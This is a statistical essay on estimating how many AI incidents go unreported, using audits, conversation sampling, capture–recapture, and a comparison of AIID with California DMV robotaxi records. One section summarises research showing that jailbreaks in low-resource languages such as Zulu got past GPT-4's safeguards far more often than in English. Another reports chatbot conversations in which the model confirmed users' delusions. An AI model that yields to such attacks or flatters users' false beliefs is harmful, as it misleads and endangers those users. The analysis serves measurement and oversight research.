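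Many of those reporting systems relied on voluntary reports from doctors, so they are a weak test of legal duties. Sweden is a better test because its law required doctors to report serious side effects. *Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions in Sweden* (Bäckström, Mjörndal and Dahlqvist, 2004) checked hospital records and found that 86% of the serious reactions it identified had never reached the regional reporting centre.

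Aviation did far better at recording collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's databases, although reporting was mostly voluntary. At least ten other systems fed reports into the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that others had submitted.

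Sweden required reports of adverse drug reactions and got about one in seven, while American aviation mostly asked for reports of bird strikes and got about nine in ten. Two cases can't prove much about law in general, but the rates probably differ because bird strikes are easier to notice. When a plane hits a goose, pilots, mechanics and airport staff can all see the dent. A doctor whose patient develops a rash has to suspect the drug before there is anything to report, and may be the only person in a position to do so.

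AI incidents vary in how easy they are to notice and trace to software. A robotaxi crash is easy to spot, which is one reason California's collision records are so useful. An AI scribe's error in a patient's notes is more likely to go unnoticed or be put down to something else. A legal duty can make a company disclose what it knows, but it won't help much if nobody at the company has noticed that software caused the problem.

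Penalties may encourage or discourage reporting. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. But Hoefer points out that a candid report can help people who want to sue, because it may record what engineers knew and when. A company facing a large lawsuit might risk the fine rather than report. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

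Wei and Heim found that a reporting system rarely works both for teaching an industry about its mistakes and for punishing the companies responsible, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. GovAI proposes testing a "safe harbour" that would protect companies from penalties if they report early and honestly. These proposals are sensible, but this protection won't fix weak detection, because a company can't report incidents it hasn't found.

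CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. It recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. The voluntary and public reports would improve an estimate of the incident rate most if they reached people whom mandatory reporting missed, because repeat reports of the same robotaxi crash don't add to the count.

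### Auditing the deployers that stay silent

No reporting duty will get everyone to respond, but a regulator doesn't need everyone to. In *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys*, Hansen and Hurwitz (1946) addressed a similar problem with postal surveys. Questionnaires were cheap but many people ignored them, while interviews got better answers but cost far more. They proposed posting questionnaires to a large sample, then interviewing a random selection of the people who hadn't replied. Each interview would represent several of those people.

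Suppose a regulator asks 100 deployers how many AI incidents they had last year. Thirty deployers report 90 incidents between them, and the other 70 don't answer. The regulator picks 14 of the silent ones at random, sends auditors and finds 42 incidents, an average of three each. Applying that average to all 70 gives

$$\hat{N} = 90 + 70 \times \frac{42}{14} = 90 + 210 = 300$$

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same result. Each silent deployer had a one-in-five chance of an audit, so each incident the auditors found counts as five. Unlike the probabilities behind the weights discussed earlier, this one is known exactly because the regulator chose it. An audit can also reach a deployer that would never report, which ordinary weighting can't include, as long as that deployer is on the list.

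In this example, the deployers that reported also averaged three incidents each, so the regulator could have reached 300 without paying for audits by assuming that the silent deployers had the same average. But it would have had no way of knowing whether that assumption was right. If the audits had found 84 incidents instead of 42, the estimate would have been 510.

The uncertainty depends on how much the silent deployers differ from each other. Suppose the 14 audits found 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 incidents. The variance of these numbers, *s²*, is about 7.1. Because the regulator wrote to all 100 deployers, the only random error comes from which silent ones it happened to audit:

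$$\text{variance} = N_s (k-1) s^2 = 70 \times 4 \times 7.1 \approx 1{,}980$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of silent deployers, and *k* is 5 because the regulator audits one in five of them. The standard error is the square root of 1,980, or about 44 incidents. With the usual adjustment for a sample of only 14, the 95% range is roughly 204 to 396.

That range is wide, but the regulator can narrow it by paying for more audits. Auditing 28 of the 70 instead of 14 would reduce it to about 244 to 356, assuming the same variance. More reports from the 30 deployers that already cooperate would not narrow it.

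The formula works badly if a few deployers have most of the incidents. If one of the 14 had all 42 and the rest had none, the estimate would still be 300, but the standard error would be about 188. A regulator that expects this should audit all the largest silent deployers and a random sample of the small ones.

The range also leaves out mistakes by the auditors. If they find only 70% of the incidents at each silent deployer, the silent deployers together had about 300 incidents instead of 210, and the total is about 390. An AI scribe's errors could be even harder to find, because an auditor would need the original recording to compare with the notes.

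Refusals can also bias the estimate. Suppose four of the 14 refuse to let the auditors in, and the other ten have 30 incidents. An auditor who leaves out the four still gets an average of three and a total of 300. If the four refused because they had ten incidents each, the true average is five and the total is 440. Auditors doing follow-up sampling need the legal power to enter, because otherwise the same non-response problem recurs in a smaller group.

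AI audits don't usually have that power. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies, and SB 53 doesn't require them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular earlier, in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Their findings were valuable, but investigators can't estimate how many other incidents a company had if the company limits what they can examine.

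Because there are only a few frontier developers, a regulator could inspect all of them every year rather than a sample. It could use random audits for hospitals, banks and other deployers, which may number in the thousands, but it would first need a list of these deployers.

### What platforms can measure

Companies that run chatbots can search conversations for incidents instead of relying on reports. They also know the total number of conversations, so they can calculate a rate. OpenAI's self-harm figures came from this kind of search.

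Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or writing an emotional message that the user then sends unchanged. The most common severe pattern, a risk to the user's grasp of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations.

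Users tended to rate conversations with this kind of risk more favourably than others. This is a strong reason to search conversations instead of waiting for complaints, since few people will report a chatbot for agreeing with them. A database built from users' reports could miss almost all of these cases.

One in 1,300 is about 1,150 conversations out of 1.5 million, so random error is only about 6% in either direction. Errors by the AI model that labels the conversations are a much bigger concern. If *q* is the share of conversations it flags, *s* is the share of real cases it catches, and *φ* is the share of harmless conversations it flags by mistake, then

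$$\text{true share} = \frac{q - \varphi}{s - \varphi}$$

Suppose a model flags one conversation in 1,300 and catches 80% of real cases. The true share then depends heavily on how often it makes false alarms:

| Harmless conversations flagged by mistake | True share of conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,040 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,300 | 0 |

These error rates are hypothetical, but they show why a model that sounds extremely accurate may not be accurate enough. In the third row of the table, the model correctly clears 99.95% of harmless conversations, yet nearly two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

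Measuring the model's false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations takes a lot of reading. If people read 1,000 harmless conversations and the model flags none of them, the rate could still be as high as about one in 330, four times the share of conversations it flags in real use. Reading the flagged conversations is much more efficient. If people read 200 of them and find 70 real cases, the company knows that about 35% of its flags are right.

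But those are some of the most private conversations on the platform. Sharma and colleagues used a system that protects privacy by showing researchers summaries and totals instead of individual conversations. This is good for users, but it makes the labels harder to check, and researchers can't contact a user to ask what happened next. The study measured potential rather than confirmed harm, so some of the 1,150 users may have forgotten about the chat while others may have acted on it.

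A possible compromise is to ask a random group of users for permission to read their conversations and send them a follow-up survey. But those who agree might differ from those who refuse, and people with embarrassing chats are probably more likely to refuse. The company could at least compare how often the model flags conversations in the two groups.

The study covered consumers, so it provides little evidence about businesses that build Claude into their own products. It also covered only one company. A regulator that wanted a rate for all chatbots would need every large platform to use the same definitions and the same tests for labelling errors. Otherwise, a company with a more sensitive labelling model would appear to have more dangerous chatbots.

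### Why a jailbreak success rate isn't an incident rate

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. Jailbreak success rates usually measure how often a model failed when researchers were trying to make it fail, but people often quote them as if they measured how often models fail in ordinary use.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) is the best-known comparison across languages. It tested how often OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with the same 520 harmful requests in a dozen or so languages.

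| Language | Success rate against GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|
| English | 1% |
| Guarani | 16% |
| Hmong | 29% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43% |
| Zulu | 53% |
| Any of the four languages other than English | 79% |

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since then, so these are not rates for today's chatbots. They still show how much a success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The 79% is the share of requests that worked in at least one of the four languages. A single attempt in one of those languages worked, on average, about 35% of the time.

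Persistence has a similar effect. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 1% and 63% for the same model, if one measured success per attempt and the other measured success within 100 attempts.

To estimate a real-world rate from a test result, an analyst also needs to know how often people try. The example below uses the 2023 success rates and invented numbers for everything else.

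| One month | English | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Jailbreak attempts | 100,000 | 200 |
| Success per attempt | 1% | 53% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 1,000 | 106 |
| Successes per million conversations | 1 | 106 |
| Public reports | 20 | 0 |

English has nearly ten times as many successful jailbreaks as Zulu, although each attempt in English is far less likely to work. Zulu's rate of successful jailbreaks per conversation is more than 100 times as high. Someone who saw only public reports would find 20 incidents in English and none in Zulu, and might conclude that the Zulu version was safe.

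Even this calculation assumes that real attempts succeed as often as the tests did. Many users probably give up after one clumsy attempt, which would lower the true rate, but skilled attackers choose the methods that work best, which would raise it. A successful attempt also isn't necessarily an incident, because the answer may be wrong, or the person may have been curious and done nothing with it.

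Public reports are biased toward jailbreaks that are funny or shocking, because people like to post those. Someone who has found a reliable way to get help with a crime has every reason to keep quiet. A rise in reports may mean that a new jailbreak has become popular, or only that one person's screenshots have spread widely.

A platform could estimate the real rate by randomly sampling conversations in each language, oversampling rare languages, and weighting each language by its true share of conversations. Its software would have to recognise jailbreaks as well in Zulu as in English, which is doubtful if the safeguards work less well in Zulu. Attempts that get past the safeguards may also go undetected by this software, in which case the count would miss many of the successful jailbreaks.

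None of this works for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because no company has the conversations to sample.

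## Can reports alone show how much goes unreported?

When nobody can sample conversations or inspect deployers, reports are the only evidence. Some analysts think they can estimate the number of unreported incidents from the pattern of reports. Others think any such estimate only reflects the analyst's assumptions. The sceptics are right that a simple count of reports can't show how many incidents are missing, and they are mostly right about today's AI databases. But the methods they distrust have worked where people report independently of each other.

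### Why one count is not enough

Suppose a database received 100 reports last year, each about a different incident.

| Incidents | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 100 |
| 400 | 25% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 |

If the number of incidents doubles and the reporting probability halves, the count stays at 100 reports a year. Waiting longer doesn't help, because ten years of data would give 1,000 reports and the same three explanations would still fit.

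Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved this for complaints to city governments. Suppose a fallen tree attracts *r* reports a day on average and lies there for *D* days. If people report it independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one report is $1 - e^{-rD}$, so

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{incidents} \times (1 - e^{-rD})$$

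The count fixes only the product on the right, so the analyst has to add either another kind of data or an assumption.

*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) adds the assumption that floods cluster. If residents report flooding in every district around one with no reports, that district probably flooded too. In about the first four hours after Hurricane Ida hit New York in 2021, residents reported floods in 177 of 2,221 small districts. Using these reports, the model was better than simpler methods at predicting where reports would come from over the following week. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model was right about districts where nobody ever reported a flood.

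Hospitals that use the same version of an AI scribe are a bit like neighbouring districts. If 19 of 20 report that it invents drug histories, it probably does so at the twentieth too. But an analyst would need to know which hospitals use that version, and the hospitals may have set it up differently.

### What duplicate reports reveal

Liu and colleagues used duplicate reports, which most analysts delete. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the incident happened, and later reports show how readily people report fallen trees.

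They studied 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between mid-2017 and mid-2020, and more than 900,000 requests to two Chicago departments. In New York they could identify duplicates only among the 63% of requests that led to an inspection. They also removed repeat requests from the same caller where they could.

For each incident, they started the clock just after the first report. They stopped it when the city inspected or worked on the tree, or after 100 days at most. The basic estimate is

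$$\hat{r} = \frac{\text{reports after the first}}{\text{days on the clock}}$$

Suppose three fallen trees are observed for 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports, and they get one, zero and two further reports. That makes three reports in 60 days, or 0.05 a day, so the average wait for a report is 20 days. If the reporting rate is steady, the first report also took an average of 20 days, even though nobody recorded when the trees fell.

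Including the first reports would give six reports in 60 days and cut the estimated wait to 10 days, but this would be wrong because every tree on file has a first report by definition. The data leave out trees that nobody reported and the days before each first report. The choice of when to stop the clock also matters, because always stopping just before the second report would give a count of zero for every tree.

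They estimated that the first report of a typical hazardous tree took 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements and sewers, which is harder to see, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas that were denser, richer, whiter or had more college graduates, although some of these patterns differed in Chicago.

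Averaging the number of reports per incident would have hidden how quickly people in Manhattan report incidents. Inspected incidents averaged 1.12 reports in Manhattan and 1.31 in Queens. But half of Manhattan's inspections happened within 2.25 days, compared with 5.5 days in Queens, so there was less time for duplicate reports in Manhattan.

Tropical Storm Isaias provided a test in August 2020, because most of the trees reported in the following days had presumably fallen when it hit. Liu and colleagues sorted these incidents into 30 bins by predicted delay. The correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88 for the bin averages but only 0.20 for individual incidents, so the method is much better at comparing groups than at estimating when a particular tree fell.

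### From duplicates to missing incidents

The reporting rate also gives the share of incidents that nobody reports, if the analyst knows how long they last. At 0.05 reports a day, an incident that lasts 40 days gets two reports on average. Under a simple Poisson model, in which reports arrive independently at the same rate for every incident, the chance of getting none is

$$P(0) = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$$

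An average of two reports per incident therefore implies that 13.5% of incidents go unreported.

This average has to include the incidents with no reports, which a database leaves out. If the incidents on file average *m* reports, the average *μ* for all incidents satisfies

$$m = \frac{\mu}{1 - e^{-\mu}}$$

When *m* is 2, *μ* is 1.59, and the unreported share is 20% instead of 13.5%. New York's inspected tree incidents averaged 1.41 reports, which would imply that 48% of incidents went unreported. The 48% is only an illustration because it ignores how long each problem stayed open.

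The unreported share is even higher when some incidents tend to attract more reports than others. If half of all incidents average 3.9 reports and the other half average 0.1, the overall average is still two, but 46% go unreported. New York's data suggest such differences are common. In Liu and colleagues' preferred model, about two-thirds of reported incidents could never have attracted a second report, perhaps because they were personal requests to prune a tree.

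### Why the method fails for AIID

When Richards and colleagues downloaded AIID in March 2025, it had 4,743 reports of 962 incidents, an average of 4.9 per incident. By the Poisson formula, about 0.75% of incidents would be unreported, so the database would be missing only seven. That number is implausibly low given how AI incidents become public.

The formula fails because the reports are not independent. One contributor may find an incident and then file every article about it. Suppose there are 100 incidents, and one editor finds 30 of them and submits four articles on each. The listed incidents average four reports, so the formula implies that 2% of incidents are missing, although 70% are missing.

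Counting each contributor only once per incident would remove that error, but in this example it would also remove every duplicate. In the real database, Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors, who averaged about 40 submissions each. Another 934 submissions were anonymous, so nobody can tell how many people made them.

Separate contributors aren't necessarily independent either. Two people may submit different newspapers' versions of the same news agency story, and a famous incident attracts more coverage because it is already famous. Richards and colleagues found between one and 58 reports per incident. A count of 58 may reflect newspapers' interest in the story, but it is little help in estimating how many other incidents never reached a newspaper.

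Duplicates would be more useful for AI failures that many strangers can see, such as a robotaxi blocking a junction. Liu and colleagues suggest also applying the method to software bugs, which might include a fault in a popular coding agent. They warn that the method does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs or food poisoning, because the people who might report them are likely to talk to each other. A harmful chatbot conversation is even harder to handle because it usually has only one witness.

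### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists count fish by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If 300 fish have marks and 60 of the next 200 are marked, the first catch took about 30% of the lake's fish, so the lake has about 1,000. This is called capture–recapture, and it works the same way with two lists of incidents:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{300 \times 200}{60} = 1{,}000$$

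Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the lists and $n_{AB}$ is the number of incidents on both. Together the lists contain 440 different incidents, so about 560 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Databases compiled from the same newspapers violate this assumption. For example, if the true number of incidents is 1,000 and the lists are the same length, shared news sources could raise the overlap from 60 to 120.

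| Incidents on both lists | Different incidents on file | Estimated total | 95% range for random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 440 | 1,000 | 810 to 1,170 |
| 120 | 380 | 500 | 460 to 540 |

The wrong estimate also looks more precise, because a larger overlap reduces the random error. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would have no sign that the estimate left out half the incidents.

The estimate can instead be too high if the databases' editors divide up the work. If AIID's editors skipped stories because another database already had them, the overlap might fall to 30, and the estimate would rise to 2,000.

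Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM draw on substantially overlapping sources, which would make them poor candidates for this method. A list from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims or complaints to hospitals, would be better.

### A test with a known total

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture–recapture on data where he knew the true number of actions. He replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while a separate program counted every action they took, between 316 and 353 per run. He then shut down the programs that forwarded the logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, which left an average of 6.8% of actions in no log.

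One estimate compared the logs with the final state of the system, such as changed records and sent messages. Its 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. Counting them all as failures would make the result 269 out of 300.) An estimate from the two sets of logs alone succeeded in only 10 of the 277 runs and was too low by 54 actions on average. Both sets of logs had failed at the same times, so their overlap showed little about what both had missed.

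The final state was useful because it didn't pass through the same programs as the logs. News databases have no similarly independent record to compare against. Lawsuits aren't independent of the news, because the people who compile the databases often learn about lawsuits from news stories, and reporters learn about incidents from lawsuits.

### When one team collects every source

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) addresses a problem closer to AIID's. The Missing Migrants Project, run by a UN agency, recorded 1,562 deadly incidents on the route from 2014 to 2025. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. They estimated that between 2,170 and 2,952 incidents had occurred, so the project had recorded between 53%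 and 72% of them.

Their model allows for some incidents being more visible than others by sorting them into hidden classes, each with its own chance of appearing on each list and its own typical death toll. The estimated chance of appearing on any list was just over 60% for incidents with few deaths and about 75% for those with many.

The model can't fully correct for journalists repeating what officials have said. Zens and Sigman warn that any repetition left within a class would make the record look more complete than it is and the estimate too low.

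The four lists also come from a single team. If the team found an incident through a UN agency and didn't look for newspaper coverage, the media list would lack that incident even if newspapers had reported it. A missing overlap like this raises the estimate from the two-list formula, while repetition lowers it. An analyst could split AIID's sources into newspapers, court filings, academic papers and social media in the same way, but all of them would still have passed through AIID's editors. The estimate would mainly show how many incidents AIID's process was likely to miss.

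### Errors in matching

To count the overlap, an analyst has to recognise when the same incident appears in both databases. If 60 incidents are truly in both, missing 20 of those matches raises the estimated total from 1,000 to 1,500, and adding 20 false matches lowers it to 750.

In one set of earlier simulations, Theodoro matched records by what the agent had done instead of by an exact ID. Because of false matches, the 95% range contained the true value only about 40% of the time, compared with 95% when he used IDs. AI databases have no common ID, and two scams using fake videos of the same celebrity can look identical in a short summary.

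Allmendinger and colleagues have done much of the work needed for a comparison. They removed AIM entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed to it, and treated later lawsuits as part of the original incident. They attributed 2,872 of their 9,001 incidents to AIID and AIAAIC combined, and the other 6,129 to AIM. These totals don't show how many incidents AIM shares with the other two databases, because they merged matching AIM records into the incidents already listed there. Even if the overlap were known, the databases' shared news sources would bias the estimate.

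### Incidents that no list could contain

Lists can mislead even if their editors share no sources. Suppose each of two lists has a 50% chance of including each of 500 easily noticed incidents, and a 10% chance of including each of another 500 obscure ones.

| | True number | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 500 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 500 |
| Obscure | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 500 |
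| Both groups together | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 130 | 692 |

The combined estimate is 308 too low because incidents that are likely to appear on one list are also likely to appear on the other. Estimating each group separately fixes this, provided the database records whatever makes an incident obscure.

No way of grouping incidents can account for those with no chance of being on any list. Suppose the lists of 300 and 200 incidents are independent and share 60, which gives a correct estimate of 1,000 incidents that could have been listed. AI scribes might also have made errors that no patient or doctor noticed. These errors would be on neither list and wouldn't change the overlap, so the estimate would be 1,000 whether there were 4,000 of them or 40,000.

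Theodoro found a similar blind spot when he gave an agent a tool for running many actions as one script. The logs recorded the script but not the actions inside it, and the agent took 86% of its actions this way. The 95% range contained the true total only 76% of the time. The method nearly always indicated that some actions were missing, but it also did so without the tool, so the warning didn't show that a whole type of action was unrecorded.

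A third list allows a more flexible model but doesn't remove the basic problem. Incidents can now fall into seven observable combinations, from "only on A" to "on all three", and the analyst has to estimate how many fall into the eighth, "on none". The usual models can allow for pairs of lists that tend to include the same incidents, but they still assume no further connection among all three lists. The seven observed counts can't test that assumption.

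### What an analyst can claim without these assumptions

The safest claim is a lower bound on the number of incidents. If two lists together contain 440 different confirmed incidents, at least 440 occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues' merged list sets a minimum of about 9,000 incidents since January 2016, if their screening and matching were accurate.

Mengesha and colleagues call database counts a "hard lower bound", which is true only after someone has removed duplicates and checked the claims. They think even a database that counts some incidents twice is probably a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many other incidents go unreported. That is likely, but it rests on a judgement about underreporting that can't be proved from the database.

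A lower bound can also be too low to be very useful. A regulator could learn almost nothing about the size of the problem from the three individual chatbot self-harm cases in AIM for 2025, even if the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations were 100 times too high.

An upper bound requires an assumed minimum for the reporting probability, here the chance that an incident appears on at least one list:

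$$N \leq \frac{\text{incidents on file}}{p_{\min}}$$

With 440 incidents on file, the upper bound on the total number of incidents is 2,200 if at least 20% are reported, 8,800 if the minimum is 5%, and 44,000 if it is 1%. If the share reported could be zero, there is no upper bound. Random audits could justify a minimum, but only for the kinds of incident that auditors can detect.

Comparisons between groups need a similar check. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests the E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to explain away an observed difference. For a risk ratio *RR*, it is

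$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

If highly automated systems have three times the reported harm rate of other systems, *E* is about 5.4. An unmeasured trait, such as use in a riskier industry, would have to be linked to both automation and harm by a factor of at least 5.4 to account for the whole difference. But the formula covers only unmeasured causes of harm, not unequal reporting. If incidents involving highly automated systems were three times as likely to be reported, that alone would explain the ratio. An analyst who used the E-value to judge reporting bias would therefore overestimate how robust the result is.

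Sensitivity analysis replaces a single assumption with a range of them. For two lists, the analyst can vary the odds ratio, which is the odds of being on list B for incidents on list A, divided by the same odds for incidents not on A. An odds ratio of 1 means that the lists are independent. The number of missing incidents is

$$\text{missing} = \text{odds ratio} \times \frac{\text{only on A} \times \text{only on B}}{\text{on both}}$$

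In the example with 120 shared incidents, 180 are only on A and 80 only on B, so the fraction equals 120.

| Assumed odds ratio | Missing incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 500 |
| 2 | 240 | 620 |
| 5 | 600 | 980 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 1,580 |

The true total of 1,000 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 5.2, but nothing in the lists points to that row.

Theodoro tried this approach on his 277 runs. When he assumed independence, the range contained the true value in 250 of them. Allowing an odds ratio of up to 1.5 raised that number to 271 and made the ranges about 70% wider. Allowing up to 2 widened them further but didn't capture the true value in any more runs. He chose these limits after seeing the results, and in most of his runs the logs and the final state were close to independent. A limit of 1.5 would be hard to defend for databases that draw on the same news.

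An analyst can also calculate how dependent the lists would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose someone claims that the two lists, which have 380 incidents between them, include most incidents. That claim is false if more than 380 are missing. The estimate of 500 assumes the lists are independent and implies that 120 are missing, so the odds ratio would have to exceed 380/120, or about 3.2. It is easier for readers to judge whether shared news sources could make the lists that dependent than to judge the estimate of 500 on its own.

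## Do adjusted media reports match official records?

An official record can supply the total that news-based lists lack. Few AI incidents have such a record, but companies testing self-driving cars in California must tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days about any collision that causes injury, death or property damage. Abraham and colleagues, who also estimated AIID's reporting delays, compared these collision reports with AIID's incidents.

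### The California comparison

The comparison ran from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, and the DMV had between zero and 22 collisions. (The paper gives the length of the period as 85 months, but those dates span only 74.)

If AIID captured a steady share of collisions, its count and the DMV's should rise and fall together. Their Pearson correlation was 0.123, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. A straight line based on the DMV's count would therefore account for about 1.5% of the variation in AIID's (0.123² ≈ 0.015).

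Slow news coverage might have hidden a stronger correlation, so the researchers shifted the AIID series by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with AIID two months behind the DMV. This correlation was not statistically significant, though they interpret it as a sign of media delay. With 13 shifts to choose from, the highest correlation between two unrelated series of this length would typically be about 0.18. The AIID series also appears to use the date of each incident rather than the date of its first report, in which case slow reporting would not shift it.

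They then sorted each month into one of six phases adapted from public health, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated" (persistent but under control). A month's phase depended on how its count compared with the average and whether counts had been rising. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would give 9.7%, based on how often each phase appeared in each record. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

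$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

This test was harsh because agreement could not have exceeded 46%. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that the DMV series never entered. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, or one in three. That is still poor, though better than the roughly one in five expected by chance.

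The clearest disagreement involved the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise suspended its service, and its collisions in the DMV record fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. AIID's count was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone relying on AIID could have thought that robotaxis became more dangerous after the suspension.

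### Scope and noise

The two records cover different things. AIID's series includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas with a human supervising. It also includes an allegation that Tesla misrepresented its software and a case implicating the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. Tesla crashes are common in AIID, where Richards and colleagues found 41 among 962 incidents.

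The DMV's records include many minor collisions that few newspapers would cover. Alam, Zhang and colleagues analysed 970 DMV reports in *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots* and found that 266 were rear-end crashes involving a stopped self-driving car.

Even if the scope had matched, AIID had too few incidents for a correlation near 1. Suppose the DMV's collisions average nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and each has a 7% chance of reaching AIID. AIID would then get about 0.6 incidents a month, close to its real average. The expected correlation is

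$$r = \sqrt{\frac{pV}{pV + (1-p)m}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.07 \times 25}{0.07 \times 25 + 0.93 \times 9}} \approx 0.42$$

where *p* is the reporting probability, *m* is the average number of collisions and *V* is their variance. If half of AIID's incidents instead came from other places or other kinds of car, and had no connection with the DMV's collisions, the correlation would fall to about 0.22.

With 74 months of data, the 95% range around the observed correlation of 0.123 runs from about −0.11 to 0.34. That range includes 0.22, so the result is compatible with a database that captures a constant share of Californian collisions and adds unrelated incidents. It is also compatible with a reporting probability that changes a lot from month to month. The comparison shows that monthly AIID counts are a bad substitute for DMV counts, but we can't tell from it how much of the mismatch comes from reporting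 bias.

### Gaps in the official record

Abraham and colleagues treat the DMV's collision reports as the closest thing to ground truth, but those reports are also incomplete. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies had to report collisions to the DMV only for vehicles with testing permits before 28 April 2026. Companies with permits for commercial service reported crashes anyway, but the totals suggest they left some out. The federal road safety regulator had 1,352 California crashes on file from 2021 onwards, while the 970 state reports that Alam and colleagues analysed go back to October 2014.

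Double counting may explain some of the gap, since *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that several federal reports can describe the same crash. But if the state missed more crashes as commercial services grew, AIID's counts could have tracked the true number and still not matched the DMV's.

The Cruise case shows how an official record can go wrong. The California DMV revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the car dragged the pedestrian. The DMV's public list of collision reports has no Cruise report dated 2 October 2023, the day of the crash, though it may be listed under another date. AIID has an entry for the crash.

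The media were the better source on robotaxis stalling in traffic, because the DMV knew about these stalls only from news stories and social media.

The state's mileage figures are also incomplete. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 AIID incidents from December 2020 to November 2024 by 23.4 million miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. But some of those incidents happened outside California, and the miles come from the DMV's yearly testing reports. The latest of these reports covers only vehicles with testing permits (California DMV, 2026). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, far more than the testing reports show for all companies combined.

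The calculated rate fell over the period, but the fall was not statistically significant. Including the missing commercial miles would probably make it steeper. The researchers may therefore be right that growing use, rather than rising risk, explains the number of incidents, but their data don't establish this.

### A cleaner test

A better test would look for individual crashes in both records instead of comparing monthly totals.

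| | The existing comparison | A cleaner one |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Several states in AIID, California in the DMV record | The same area in both |
| Vehicles | Includes supervised Teslas | The same companies' driverless cars |
| Events | Crashes, allegations and a navigation app | Crashes that injured someone |
| Exposure | Test miles only | All driverless miles in that area |

The federal regulator's records could supply the crashes. They contain 218 injury crashes since 2021, including 183 with minor injuries and seven with serious ones, as well as two deaths. If researchers searched AIID for each crash and found six of the seven serious ones but only 18 of the 183 minor ones, the reporting probabilities would be 86% and 10%. Repeating the search for each year would show whether those probabilities had changed, although seven serious crashes are too few to reveal a small change.

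To test whether adjusted media reports match official records, the researchers could then weight AIID's incidents using the probabilities from earlier years and compare the result with the official total for a later year. The existing comparison barely tests this, because AIID's counts were almost entirely unadjusted. The delay correction affected only the last six months, nobody weighted for unreported incidents, and the researchers decided that self-driving cars needed no adjustment for media attention.

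### Adjusting deepfake counts for publicity

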